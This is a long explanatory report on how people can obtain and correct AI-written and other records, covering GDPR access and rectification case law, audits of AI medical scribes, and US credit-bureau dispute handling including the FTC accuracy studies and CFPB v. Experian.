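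A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. The ruling addresses a problem that *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) had described a few months earlier. Companies often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them even from people who request access, so those people never learn that there is anything to correct. The ruling gives them a way to challenge a refusal, but the process is slow. CK waited more than five years for the ruling after the firm lost in 2019, and her case then went back to the court in Vienna.

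The right to an explanation also applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier case, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But prison staff who weigh an estimate of future violence alongside what they know of a prisoner are probably making the decision themselves, as is a social worker who approves an AI draft. The people affected may still have a right to a copy of the entry, but they can't count on an explanation of how the software produced it.

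### What organisations send back

To test the right of access, Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann requested personal data from the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Their study, published in 2020, found that between 19% and 26% of the vendors were unreachable or didn't reply, depending on the round, and that vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests. Between 7% and 13% of the replies contained deceptive or misleading statements. The results got worse after the GDPR took effect in 2018, which suggests that stricter law doesn't reliably produce better replies.

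René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten reached a similar conclusion in 2018, after volunteers had sent more than a hundred requests to various organisations and shared the replies. Many of the organisations broke the rules. The volunteers found it easier to judge a reply when they could compare it with others, since someone with only one reply has little idea what is missing from it. Parents whose councils use the same transcription tool could also compare replies. If one council sends a transcript and another claims that the tool doesn't produce any, parents have reason to question the second council's claim.

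Neither study gives a failure rate for care files. Unlike many app makers, a council has staff who regularly handle access requests, but it also has to search through far more material and remove other people's details. The studies do show that someone who gets a reply cannot assume it is complete.

### A request for an AI-written care note

Suppose a mother in England has heard that a social worker's note of a home visit describes her as suicidal. She could send the council's data protection officer this request:

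> I am making an access request under Article 15 of the UK GDPR about the home visit to my family on 3 March 2026. Please send me:
>
> 1. the note of the visit, and any assessment or report that repeats information from it;
> 2. the audio recording and the full transcript, including the speaker labels;
> 3. all earlier versions of the note, including any draft by an AI tool and anything about me that staff typed into the tool;
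> 4. the source of any information about me that I did not give you;
> 5. the name of each organisation that has received this information, including the supplier of the AI tool;
> 6. any score, category or risk level that you have given me, and an explanation of how you reached it.
>
> Please tell me which of these, if any, you have deleted and when, and which you are withholding and why. Please keep the recording in the meantime, as I may need it for a legal claim.

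Some of this goes beyond what the council clearly has to provide. For example, Article 15 doesn't expressly require it to give the date of a deletion, and it may not have to explain a risk level that a social worker decided. Asking is still worthwhile, because a numbered list makes it easy to see which items the council has skipped.

| Missing from the reply | Error that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
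| Recording | The tool invented a remark, misheard one or left one out |
| Transcript with speaker labels | The tool credited the mother with something her sister said |
| Earlier versions | The AI draft was right and a later edit changed its meaning, or the reverse |
| Sources | The remark came from an old report, or from another person's file |
| Recipients | The court or the child's school still has a copy of the wrong note |
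| Explanation of the risk level | The level rests on an event that never happened |

A missing recording is the most serious gap, because the reply can look complete without it. If the mother said "I've never thought about killing myself" and the speech recognition software missed the word "never", the transcript would have her saying the opposite, and the language model's summary would repeat the error. If the council then sent her the note, the first draft and the transcript, all three would agree, and only the audio would show that she had said "never".

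## Recognising an error and proving it

When the mother's copy of the file arrives, she has to spot what is wrong in it and then convince someone at the council. That person has reasons to trust the note. A qualified social worker approved it, it is well written, and later documents may repeat it.

### What readers notice

The best evidence that people catch errors in their own records predates AI note-taking. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients of three American health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting misspellings. Of those 4,830, 42.3% considered the worst mistake they found somewhat or very serious,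 or about one in eleven of all the respondents who had read a note.

Many of these mistakes would have been hard for anyone else to spot. A pianist who had gone to the doctor about hand pain found a note saying there was none. Other patients found answers recorded for them to questions nobody had asked. Some patients also caught errors that their doctors could have found in the file. One compared the summary of a pathology report, which listed two positive lymph nodes, with the detailed report, which listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the extra node changed the treatment plan.

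The researchers did not check the patients' claims against the records, and some of the "mistakes" may have been disagreements. Only 21.7% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and patients with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Smaller surveys found lower shares of patients reporting mistakes: 17.8% of 445 in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, and 12.4% of 210 in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*. All three surveys measured how many patients reported mistakes, which is not an error rate. The researchers in the 210-patient study had no access to the records, so they could not tell whether patients had found most of the errors or only a few.

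People can usually describe an error briefly if they have somewhere to do it. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analysed 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records, of which 590 concerned wrong or missing information or disagreement with an entry. One patient wrote that the injured foot was the left, not the right.

Patients' evidence about AI-written notes still consists mostly of individual cases and complaints. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found similar errors in drug names and diagnoses. People should recognise an invented drug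 habit just as easily whether a doctor or a machine wrote it, so the older surveys are probably a fair guide to how readers handle fabrications.

### What readers miss

Omissions are harder to recognise because the reader has to remember what was said and notice that it isn't there. Patients can do this for things they care about. One respondent in the survey by Bell and colleagues complained that a note left out a long discussion of dangerously low blood pressure. But a patient who mentions in passing that his father died young of heart disease may not know that this matters, and won't look for it in the note. General practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* reported that AI summaries occasionally left out essential information or risk factors.

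Audits differ on what share of errors are omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one significant error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. They counted an error only if two AI models, instructed to refute it, could not. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits, though differences in counting methods could explain the whole gap. In the survey of 445 patients, most of those who described an error had noticed wrong information, and fewer had noticed missing information. If the higher audit figures are closer to the truth, readers are probably overlooking many omissions.

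People can also miss errors recorded as technical codes. In American medical coding, R45.851 means suicidal ideation, but a patient who saw only the code on a bill would have no reason to object to it. One of Bell's respondents, who had gone to the doctor with a cold, caught a wrong code only because the record showed it in words, as a test for a sexually transmitted disease.

Some errors can be seen only by comparing many records. Social Work Today describes a study of AI summaries of care records from an English local authority, in which some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. Summaries about men were much more likely to include words such as "disabled" and "complex". A woman could agree with every sentence of her own summary and still get less care because of it.

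Readers also differ in how many errors they catch. In Bell's survey, 25.6% of people with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those who had not studied beyond high school. Doctors are unlikely to make half as many mistakes in the records of less educated patients, so those patients probably miss more errors or feel less sure that what they have found is one.

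### What counts as inaccurate

Gloucestershire County Council tells residents that the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 treats data as inaccurate when it is factually wrong or misleading about a fact. The GDPR does not define inaccuracy, so European courts have had to work out a definition.

The leading case is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time and asked the accountants' institute for his data. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, claiming it was not personal data. The court disagreed, holding that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that the right to rectification can apply to a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments.

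Nowak could not, however, correct his wrong answers, because the judges held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers show that. But a script would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with another candidate's, or if a comment did not correctly record what the examiner thought.

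A care note should show what the client told the social worker, what the worker saw and what the worker concluded, so the test for an error depends on the kind of entry.

**Factual errors** are the simplest to prove. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a criminal record that lists grievous bodily harm when the conviction was for actual bodily harm. A court document is enough to prove this error.

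Whether somebody made a **reported statement** is a separate question from whether it is true. The ICO's guidance allows police to keep an accurate record of an allegation even if the allegation is unfounded. If a neighbour told the council that the mother drinks, she can't get the entry removed by proving that she is sober, but the entry is inaccurate if the neighbour never said it. A summary that leaves out the neighbour and states as fact that the mother drinks is also misleading, and a summarising tool can easily make this mistake when it shortens the text.

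**Professional opinions** are difficult to challenge directly. According to the ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected*, it is hard to argue that an opinion is inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells people that an organisation does not have to change a third party's opinion about them. Gloucestershire adds the person's own view to the record so that later readers see both.

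Nowak's point about the examiner's comments matters much more when AI drafts the record. Suppose ChatGPT wrote the line about "genuine care and unwavering dedication" in the Victorian child-protection file, and the worker had never formed that view. The entry would then misstate the worker's opinion, whether or not the line was true of the woman. The council could reply that the worker adopted the opinion by approving the draft, so it makes sense to ask the worker what the opinion rests on. If the worker can't point to anything, that is better evidence of an error than an argument about whether the opinion is fair.

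Inferences, such as a risk level, depend on other data that may be wrong. In the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, an adviser to the Court of Justice suggested that people could correct the data behind a score but not the score itself. The court did not adopt that limit, and Häuselmann and Custers argue that Article 16 of the GDPR covers both.

**Predictions** are the hardest to prove wrong, because there is no outcome yet to compare them with. An estimate that a prisoner will be involved in three violent incidents next year isn't true or false today, but it can still be miscalculated, for example if it counts a fight that involved a different prisoner.

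An organisation may also have good reason to keep an old mistake on file. The ICO gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, which should usually stay in the medical record next to the right one because it explains the treatment. That reason applies to an invented remark only if somebody acted on it.

### How much proof a record-keeper can demand

The Court of Justice dealt with proof in the Deldits case. In 2014, Hungary's asylum authority granted refugee status to VP, an Iranian, because of VP's transgender identity. It relied on certificates from medical specialists that described VP as born female, with a male gender identity, but then registered VP as female. When VP used the same certificates to ask for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

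The CJEU ruled against the authority's practice in March 2025. According to its press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an authority can ask for relevant and sufficient evidence of the inaccuracy, but only what is reasonable. It can never insist on surgery, and a medical certificate may be enough. Under the judgment, extracted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), only legislation can restrict the right to rectification, so an office can't do so through its own administrative practice.

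By the same reasoning, a record-keeper that made the only recording and then deleted it should not be able to reject a correction because the person has no recording. No court has to read Deldits that way, and British courts don't have to follow it because it was decided after Brexit, though they may take it into account.

Record-keepers can also use the purpose test in their favour. Hungary's supreme court has since rejected a claim by a transgender woman who wanted the country's personal data and address register to list her as female. It reasoned that this register takes its entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, argues that the decision violates EU law, because the register exists to identify people in everyday life. Szabó advised the claimant's lawyer, so this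 is one side's account. A council could similarly argue that a care note records only what the social worker believed at the time. That might work for the social worker's opinion, but not for a sentence about what the client said.

The ICO also expects the organisation to take reasonable steps to investigate and to be able to show that it did. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right of rectification policy and procedure* tells staff to put more effort into checking data that they use for significant decisions. That should clearly include an entry that could affect where a child lives.

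### Three obstacles to correcting inferences

In 2024, Häuselmann and Custers concluded from European and national case law that people must support a correction with objectively verifiable evidence. This works for a date of birth, but they identify three problems with requiring it for inferences.

*The inference may not be verifiable.* A bank that labels someone a high credit risk can refuse to change the label because nobody can prove what the person will do. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which organisations would have to show that the data and methods behind important inferences are sound. Häuselmann and Custers object that companies could simply claim that their methods are reliable, since admitting otherwise would incriminate them. Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove think the law should ask whether a prediction is fair and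 whether it does unwarranted harm, rather than whether it is accurate. That is reasonable, but someone who has to use the present law will usually do better to look for a wrong fact behind the prediction.

*The inference may be subjective.* If software analyses a phone call and labels the caller "angry", only the caller knows what they felt, and their word is not objective evidence. The software's label may also be unreliable. In one study that Häuselmann and Custers cite, eight commercial systems for reading emotions from faces had accuracy rates between 48% and 62%. Jef Ausloos, Michael Veale and René Mahieu suggest keeping both versions on file when the organisation has good reasons to disagree, and requiring it to consider both. But the law does not specify how much weight the person's version should get, so a busy reader could ignore it.

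The person may not know about the inference. Privacy notices are too general to reveal it, so the person has to make an access request. The right to a copy includes data the organisation generated itself.

Häuselmann and Custers would prefer to reverse the burden of proof. If someone contested an inference that software had produced, the organisation would have to correct it or stop using it, unless it could show that its own interests outweighed that person's. This would help people against a shop or an advertiser, but it might do much less against a child protection service, which could argue that its interest in keeping a possible warning sign on file outweighs the parent's objection. The proposal would require a change to the GDPR.

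### Evidence about an AI-written entry

An AI-written note can exist in four versions: the recording, the transcript, the AI draft and the note the worker filed. The earliest version that contains the disputed words usually shows where they came from.

| Recording | Transcript | AI draft | Filed note | Likely origin of the disputed remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | The worker or a later editor added it |
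| Absent | Absent | Present | Present | The language model invented it, or took it from other material |
| Absent | Present | Present | Present | The speech recognition software misheard |
| Present, another speaker | Present, wrong speaker | Present | Present | The software mixed up the speakers |

The recording is the best evidence of what people said, but someone has to listen to enough of it. In one of Fox and colleagues' test consultations, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the AI-written note recorded the splint as applied. Anyone who played only the first few seconds would have concluded the note was right.

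A raw transcript is useful for tracing an error that the language model made, but not one that the speech recognition software made.

Edit logs show who changed a note and when. They can also show whether a worker had time to check a note before approving it. If the worker approved a three-page note forty seconds after the tool produced it, the worker can't have read it carefully, and the council should not treat the approval as independent confirmation. Many logs contain much less detail, as the Victorian case showed.

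Contradictions inside the file can expose an error even when all the earlier versions are gone. Fox and colleagues found that scribes had written up patients' accounts on the telephone as physical examinations. A patient who finds "abdomen soft" in the note of a phone call can prove the error without a recording, because nobody can feel an abdomen over the phone. Most contradictions show only that something is wrong. If one document records two lymph nodes and another records three, somebody still has to check the laboratory's findings to learn which number is correct.

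### A false report of suicidal thoughts

Suppose the council's note of the visit on 3 March includes the sentence "Mum disclosed suicidal thoughts", but she never said anything of the kind. Social Work Today reports that this has happened with real tools. A patient who responded to the survey in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* found a similar error in their psychiatric record, a note falsely describing them as "suicidal for years".

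The mother should begin by saying that she did not make the reported statement during the visit. A doctor's letter confirming that she is mentally well wouldn't contradict the entry, because people can have suicidal thoughts in March and be well in June. The ICO advises people to state what is wrong, explain how the organisation should correct it, and supply any evidence they have. She could ask the council to remove the sentence, check the recording of the whole visit, and look for the same claim in later documents.

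If the recording exists and contains no such remark, the sentence is inaccurate whatever its source, but the council should still find out where it came from. If the speech recognition software dropped a "never", it may have mistranscribed other parts of the same conversation. If the language model invented the remark, other families' notes may contain similar inventions. If a manager ordered a fuller assessment because of the sentence, the file should keep a clearly marked record of the mistake so that later readers can understand why the assessment happened.

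If the council has deleted the recording, she has to rely on weaker evidence. A text message she sent that evening about the visit could confirm her account, as could a sister who was in the room. The social worker may remember the conversation or have handwritten notes. An important question is whether the worker remembers hearing the remark or only reading it in the note, because people can easily confuse the two after a few weeks.

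The council's behaviour may be the best evidence left. A social worker who hears a parent talk about suicide would normally ask more questions, tell a manager, and contact a doctor or crisis team. If the file shows none of this, and the worker booked the next visit for six weeks later, either the worker ignored a serious warning or there was no warning. But if a manager read the note and ordered an assessment, the assessment doesn't confirm that the mother talked about suicide, because the manager was reacting to the note.

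Data protection law does not clearly settle who wins if there isn't enough evidence to show whether the data is accurate. Häuselmann and Custers explain that the person asking for rectification has to show that the data is wrong. But the GDPR also makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that its data is accurate, which a council that destroyed the recording will struggle to do. In care proceedings in England, the council has to prove the facts it relies on to the standard of the balance of probabilities, so the mother's lawyer can ask what supports the sentence apart from the note.

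Outside court, the likeliest result is that the council keeps the sentence and attaches her denial. That leaves a confident professional statement next to an objection from a parent under investigation, and most readers will probably believe the professional. She should ask the council to replace the sentence with an account of what it actually knows:

> An AI-generated summary of the visit on 3 March 2026 attributed suicidal thoughts to the mother. She denies saying this. The council deleted the recording on 2 April. The social worker does not remember the remark, and the file shows no action in response to it.

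A council that doesn't know whether she said it can agree to this wording without taking her side, and a judge who reads it will see how little evidence there is.

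## What happens to a dispute: the evidence from credit reporting

Councils and hospitals answer objections like the mother's one at a time, and outsiders rarely learn the outcome. The US credit bureaus are much easier to study. Anyone can get a free copy of their credit report, the law gives the bureau a deadline for answering a dispute, and a person who gets a bad answer can sue. Most entries are also short facts, such as a balance or a date, so researchers can easily compare an old report with a new one.

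Roughly 30,000 furnishers supply data to the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to the *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The FTC's two studies of credit reports predate generative AI, but the bureaus automated much of their work on disputes long ago, and public bodies may do the same if objections to AI-written records become common.

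### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a man in Ohio owes $2,000 on a credit card, and the bank agrees to accept $1,200 and close the account. He pays, but his Experian report still shows $800 overdue. He could dispute the entry with the bank, but he chooses to do it on Experian's website and attaches the bank's letter agreeing to the settlement.

Experian has five business days to pass the dispute to the bank, and normally 30 days to finish its investigation. The bureaus send disputes to furnishers such as the bank through a shared system called e-OSCAR, using an electronic form called an Automated Credit Dispute Verification (ACDV), on which a short code stands for the person's complaint. Since 2013 people have been able to upload supporting documents online for the bureau to send with the form, and the FTC reported that the lender must review them before completing it.

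The code can easily misstate the dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is suing Experian over its handling of disputes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), the CFPB alleges that Experian's website had no option for a settled debt and told people who had settled to choose "Account paid in full". If so, the bank would check whether the man had paid in full, see that he had paid $1,200 of $2,000, and truthfully reply that he hadn't. His letter would clear this up, but the CFPB also alleges that Experian fails to forward relevant documents. Experian denies that it broke the law.

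Even with the right code, the bank may only look up the account in its own database, which is probably where the wrong balance came from. If the employee who agreed to the settlement never entered it there, the bank will find the same wrong balance.

When the bank replies, Experian has to correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. It isn't supposed to accept the bank's answer automatically. The judge in the Experian case cited an earlier ruling that "exclusive reliance on ACDV procedures does not suffice" to show a reasonable investigation. After its investigation, Experian sends the man a notice of the result. If the entry stays, he can add a statement to his file, dispute it again, complain to the CFPB or sue. To win in court, he must show that the entry is inaccurate or misleading, as well as that the investigation was inadequate.

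Real disputes can fail even with good evidence. In March 2026 the American news organisation ProPublica described the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado. Her credit reports listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score had fallen by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her.

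A phone call to the account manager would probably have settled the matter. TransUnion did not discuss Sheppard's case with ProPublica, but said it can't change a furnisher's data without sufficient documentation and clear instructions. Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

### The FTC's 2012 accuracy study

Researchers can't tell from a credit report alone whether a debt is real, so the FTC's contractors invited a random sample of people with credit files to check their own, and 1,001 took part. A member of the study team went through each participant's three credit reports with them by phone. If the participant thought an item was wrong and it could affect their credit score, the team wrote a dispute letter for them to sign and post. The letter did not mention the study. At least eight weeks later, the team obtained the reports again, and FICO, whose credit score most US lenders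 use, calculated how any changes had affected the participants' scores.

| Outcome | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The 52 people in the last row probably gained the most, since lenders may offer better interest rates to people in a better tier. For more than half of the 129 whose scores changed, the largest change was less than 20 points, and nine people's scores went down.

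Of the 262 people who disputed items, the bureaus changed all the disputed items for 97, only some for 109, and none for 56. They changed 864 (55%) of the 1,561 disputed items with a known outcome.

The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry, which a bureau can do without finding an error. The 21% therefore can't be read as the share of Americans with a wrong credit report. If a furnisher never replies, for example, the bureau has to delete the entry even if it is true. The CFPB alleges that Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts between February 2019 and February 2020 instead of investigating them within 30 days. The FTC would have counted a person whose true debt was deleted this way as having a confirmed error.

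The figure could also be too low. Entries that the bureau refused to change may still be wrong, and people didn't dispute errors they hadn't noticed. The study also left out mistakes that don't affect a credit score, such as a wrong former address. Any estimate of how many errors disputes remove would have to rely on assumptions about these missing errors.

The participants also had more help than most people get, because someone trained explained the reports to them and wrote their letters. Few of those invited took part, with rates of 2.2% among people with the lowest credit scores and 6.7% in one group near the top. The FTC compensated for this difference by sending more invitations to people with low scores and paying them $75 instead of $25, but it could not correct for the possibility that people who already suspected an error were more likely to join.

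In 2024 the American group Consumer Reports and the non-profit WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44% found at least one error. This is higher than the FTC's figure, but the volunteers weren't a random sample, and the errors they found included wrong personal details that the FTC would not have counted. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that credit reports have got worse.

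### People whose disputes failed

In its 2015 follow-up, the FTC reported what had happened a year after the disputes. The contractors tried to phone the 179 people who still had at least one disputed item unchanged, and reached 121. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still believed that at least one entry was wrong. Of the 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 had continued or intended to continue, and four were undecided.

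The 42 people abandoned 93 disputes, because many had disputed with more than one bureau. For 40% of these disputes, they said the error wasn't important or they weren't interested in pursuing it. For another 23%, they said they didn't have time, and for 10%, they had little hope of a change. The FTC thought giving up could be reasonable, since 37% of the people whose reports did change saw no effect on their score. However, people don't know beforehand whether a correction will affect their score, so some may have given up on a correction that would have got them a cheaper loan.

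Of the 121 people, 49 said the bureau had never told them the result, and 16 couldn't remember. About half of the 56 who recalled a notice (29 in the FTC's summary, 27 in its table) said it gave no reason. The FTC acknowledged that some of the 49 may have forgotten the notice or thrown it away as junk mail. That would still be a problem, because a person who doesn't know a dispute has failed has no reason to send better evidence.

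The interviews can't show how many of the 84 were right. People do dispute true entries by mistake. In the first study, 78 participants had denied that a credit account was theirs. When the contractors reached 51 of them a year later, 14 recognised the account or thought it might be theirs. The interviews also recorded what people planned to do, which may differ from what they did. The contractors couldn't reach 58 of the 179 people, but even if all 58 had come to accept the bureau's decision, 47% of the 179 would still have disagreed with it.

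Most corrections lasted. The contractors obtained new reports for 202 of the 206 people whose reports had changed, and found that a deleted item had come back for only two. One was a man whose credit score had risen by 31 points when the bureau removed a debt of $487. A year later the debt was back, now at $817, wiping out the gain. He said nobody had told him, although the law requires the bureau to send a written notice within five business days. He thought disputing it again would be a waste of time. In the other case, a telecom account returned as a debt collector's entry.

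With only two cases, the true rate could easily be 3%, but it is probably still well below survey estimates. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office asked people who had got negative information removed whether it had come back, and 13% said it had. They were relying on memory and could report something that had happened at any time. The FTC's contractors compared actual reports, but covered only one year and only the bureaus' own files, so they would have missed old copies kept by lenders.

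### Relief rates since 2024

More recent evidence comes from complaints to the CFPB. These are different from disputes, although most people who complain about a credit bureau say they disputed the entry first. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to respond and chooses a category for the outcome. "Relief" usually means the company says it changed the credit report. The company can also close the complaint with an explanation, or give an administrative response, for instance because it believes a third party sent the complaint without permission.

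ProPublica analysed how often each bureau reported relief, using data up to February 2026.

| Bureau | Relief rate on complaints | CFPB action over disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Lawsuit filed in January 2025, still active |
| TransUnion | Roughly halved by October 2025 | Approved in July 2024, never brought |
| Equifax | No similar fall | Consent order in January 2025 |

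Four Democratic senators then wrote to Experian and TransUnion about their falling rates, and to Equifax about how it had avoided a decline. They asked for answers by 14 May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*.

The CFPB gives a more positive account, reporting that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This is compatible with ProPublica's analysis, because complaints grew faster than relief. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's annual report, puts complaints of all kinds at about 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Some 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting. Even if every 2024 complaint had been about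 credit reporting, credit reporting complaints would have grown by about 80%, while relief grew by about 60%. So although more people got relief in 2025, a person who complained was less likely to get it than in 2024.

The CFPB's total also doesn't separate the three companies. If Experian reported almost no relief and TransUnion's rate was falling, most of the increase presumably came from Equifax.

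It's harder to say how much worse the service became. The CFPB found that companies had applied different definitions of relief, so Experian may have corrected some reports but put the complaints in another category. TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel, and the bureaus don't publish the results from their internal channels. The share of reports that Experian corrected after complaints may therefore be higher than the figure of under 1%.

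The bureaus' main explanation is that many complaints are illegitimate. Experian says some credit-repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, mislead people into thinking they can get accurate information removed. This is certainly part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why Equifax was different. People can name several companies on the CFPB's form, so the three bureaus probably receive a similar mixture of real and bogus complaints. One Texan complained to all three about a fraudulent account, and only Equifax provided relief.

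The consent order may be one reason for the difference. A few days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Equifax paid $15 million to settle a CFPB case and agreed to reform its dispute process. It promised to improve its online dispute form, to stop relying on faulty information from creditors, and not to dismiss repeated disputes automatically. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must follow the order for five years after that. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus put in any effort.

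Three companies are too few to prove this, and the Equifax order doesn't mention complaints to the CFPB. Experian's rate also fell sharply while the CFPB was suing it, so a pending lawsuit was evidently not enough to prevent the drop. Perhaps Experian expected little enforcement from the CFPB by then. Kroll (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration’s Plan for Protecting Consumers* that the CFPB had brought one enforcement action since January 2025, which ended with a $1 penalty.

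Before they fell, relief rates had risen to about ten times their 2020 level after the CFPB published a critical report in 2022. Credit reports can't have become ten times as inaccurate in a few years and then improved just as suddenly. The relief rate mostly reflects how a company chooses to treat complaints, and is a poor guide to how many errors its reports contain.

### Mass complaints and automated replies

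The CFPB received about 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) attributes the growth to credit-repair firms, social media personalities who give credit advice, more people complaining, and the same people complaining repeatedly. It adds that language models and AI agents are making matters worse. It doesn't estimate how much each of these contributed, so the complaint totals don't show how many people had a real error.

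The bureaus try to filter out complaints from undisclosed third parties. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, their software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. This may catch a credit-repair firm that sends the same letter a thousand times, but also a person who asked ChatGPT to write a letter about a real error, because ChatGPT gives many people similar wording. The CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns. Sheppard's postcard from TransUnion looks like an example.

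The bureaus send mass-produced letters too. The CFPB's annual report compares how often each bureau used replies identical or nearly identical to ones it had sent more than 1,000 times. By mid-2025 all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to reply, and Experian had been taking close to the full 60 days since early 2023.

Disputed items are unlikely to get individual attention because so few people handle them. TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes about 38 million items in 2021, according to ProPublica, or about 222,000 items per worker. Working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, each worker would have had to finish an item every 32 seconds. They can't have read the documents for each item in that time, so software or the furnishers must have handled most of them. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

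The bureaus and the people who complain also disagree about whether the problem had already been disputed. From 2020 to mid-2025, about 90% of people who complained about an error or a bad investigation said they had already disputed the problem. By 2024, Experian's records matched these accounts, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. People probably exaggerate sometimes, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate more about TransUnion than about Experian. The bureaus may be recording disputes differently, or failing to match complaints to earlier disputes.

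PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the CFPB announced changes to its complaint system on 24 June 2026. People now have to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB, and the agency is considering a quick way for bureaus to return complaints from anyone who hasn't. If it does introduce one, a bureau that can't find an earlier dispute could return the complaint, and the person would have to dispute the error again.

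Outsiders will also find it harder to check how disputes are handled. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing people's own descriptions of their problems, because it considered them one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). A company's report that it resolved a complaint is one-sided too. The descriptions had helped to reveal problems (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*). Without them, researchers can count complaints about Experian but can't read what people thought was wrong.

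### CFPB v. Experian

The CFPB's lawsuit against Experian, filed on 7 January 2025, could provide much better evidence, because Experian would have to hand over internal documents. The agency later dismissed six other credit-reporting cases but continued this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). It did ask for a pause so that its new acting director could review the case, but the judge refused, according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

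The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepted nonsensical replies from furnishers. Some listed an overdue balance larger than the total debt, and others listed a first missed payment a month after the person had paid off the loan. A simple program could catch either mistake. The agency further alleges that Experian sent people notices with two contradictory results, and that it failed to pass on more than two million disputes within five business days between January 2018 and October 2021.

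The CFPB also alleges that errors stayed on file even after furnishers had admitted them. In 2020 some furnishers tried to remove people whom their records wrongly showed as joint users of an account. Experian's software rejected the corrections, and more than 1,700 people remained listed on accounts they weren't responsible for. The CFPB also says that Experian doesn't check whether a debt from a new furnisher is one it has already deleted. Debt collectors often buy old debts, so a false one could return under a new collector's name, like the telecom account in the FTC's study.

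Experian calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. In court it argued that the CFPB had sued too late and had supervised the company for years without objecting to these practices. It also argued that courts had approved its use of the automated form and that the agency had to show actual errors in people's reports.

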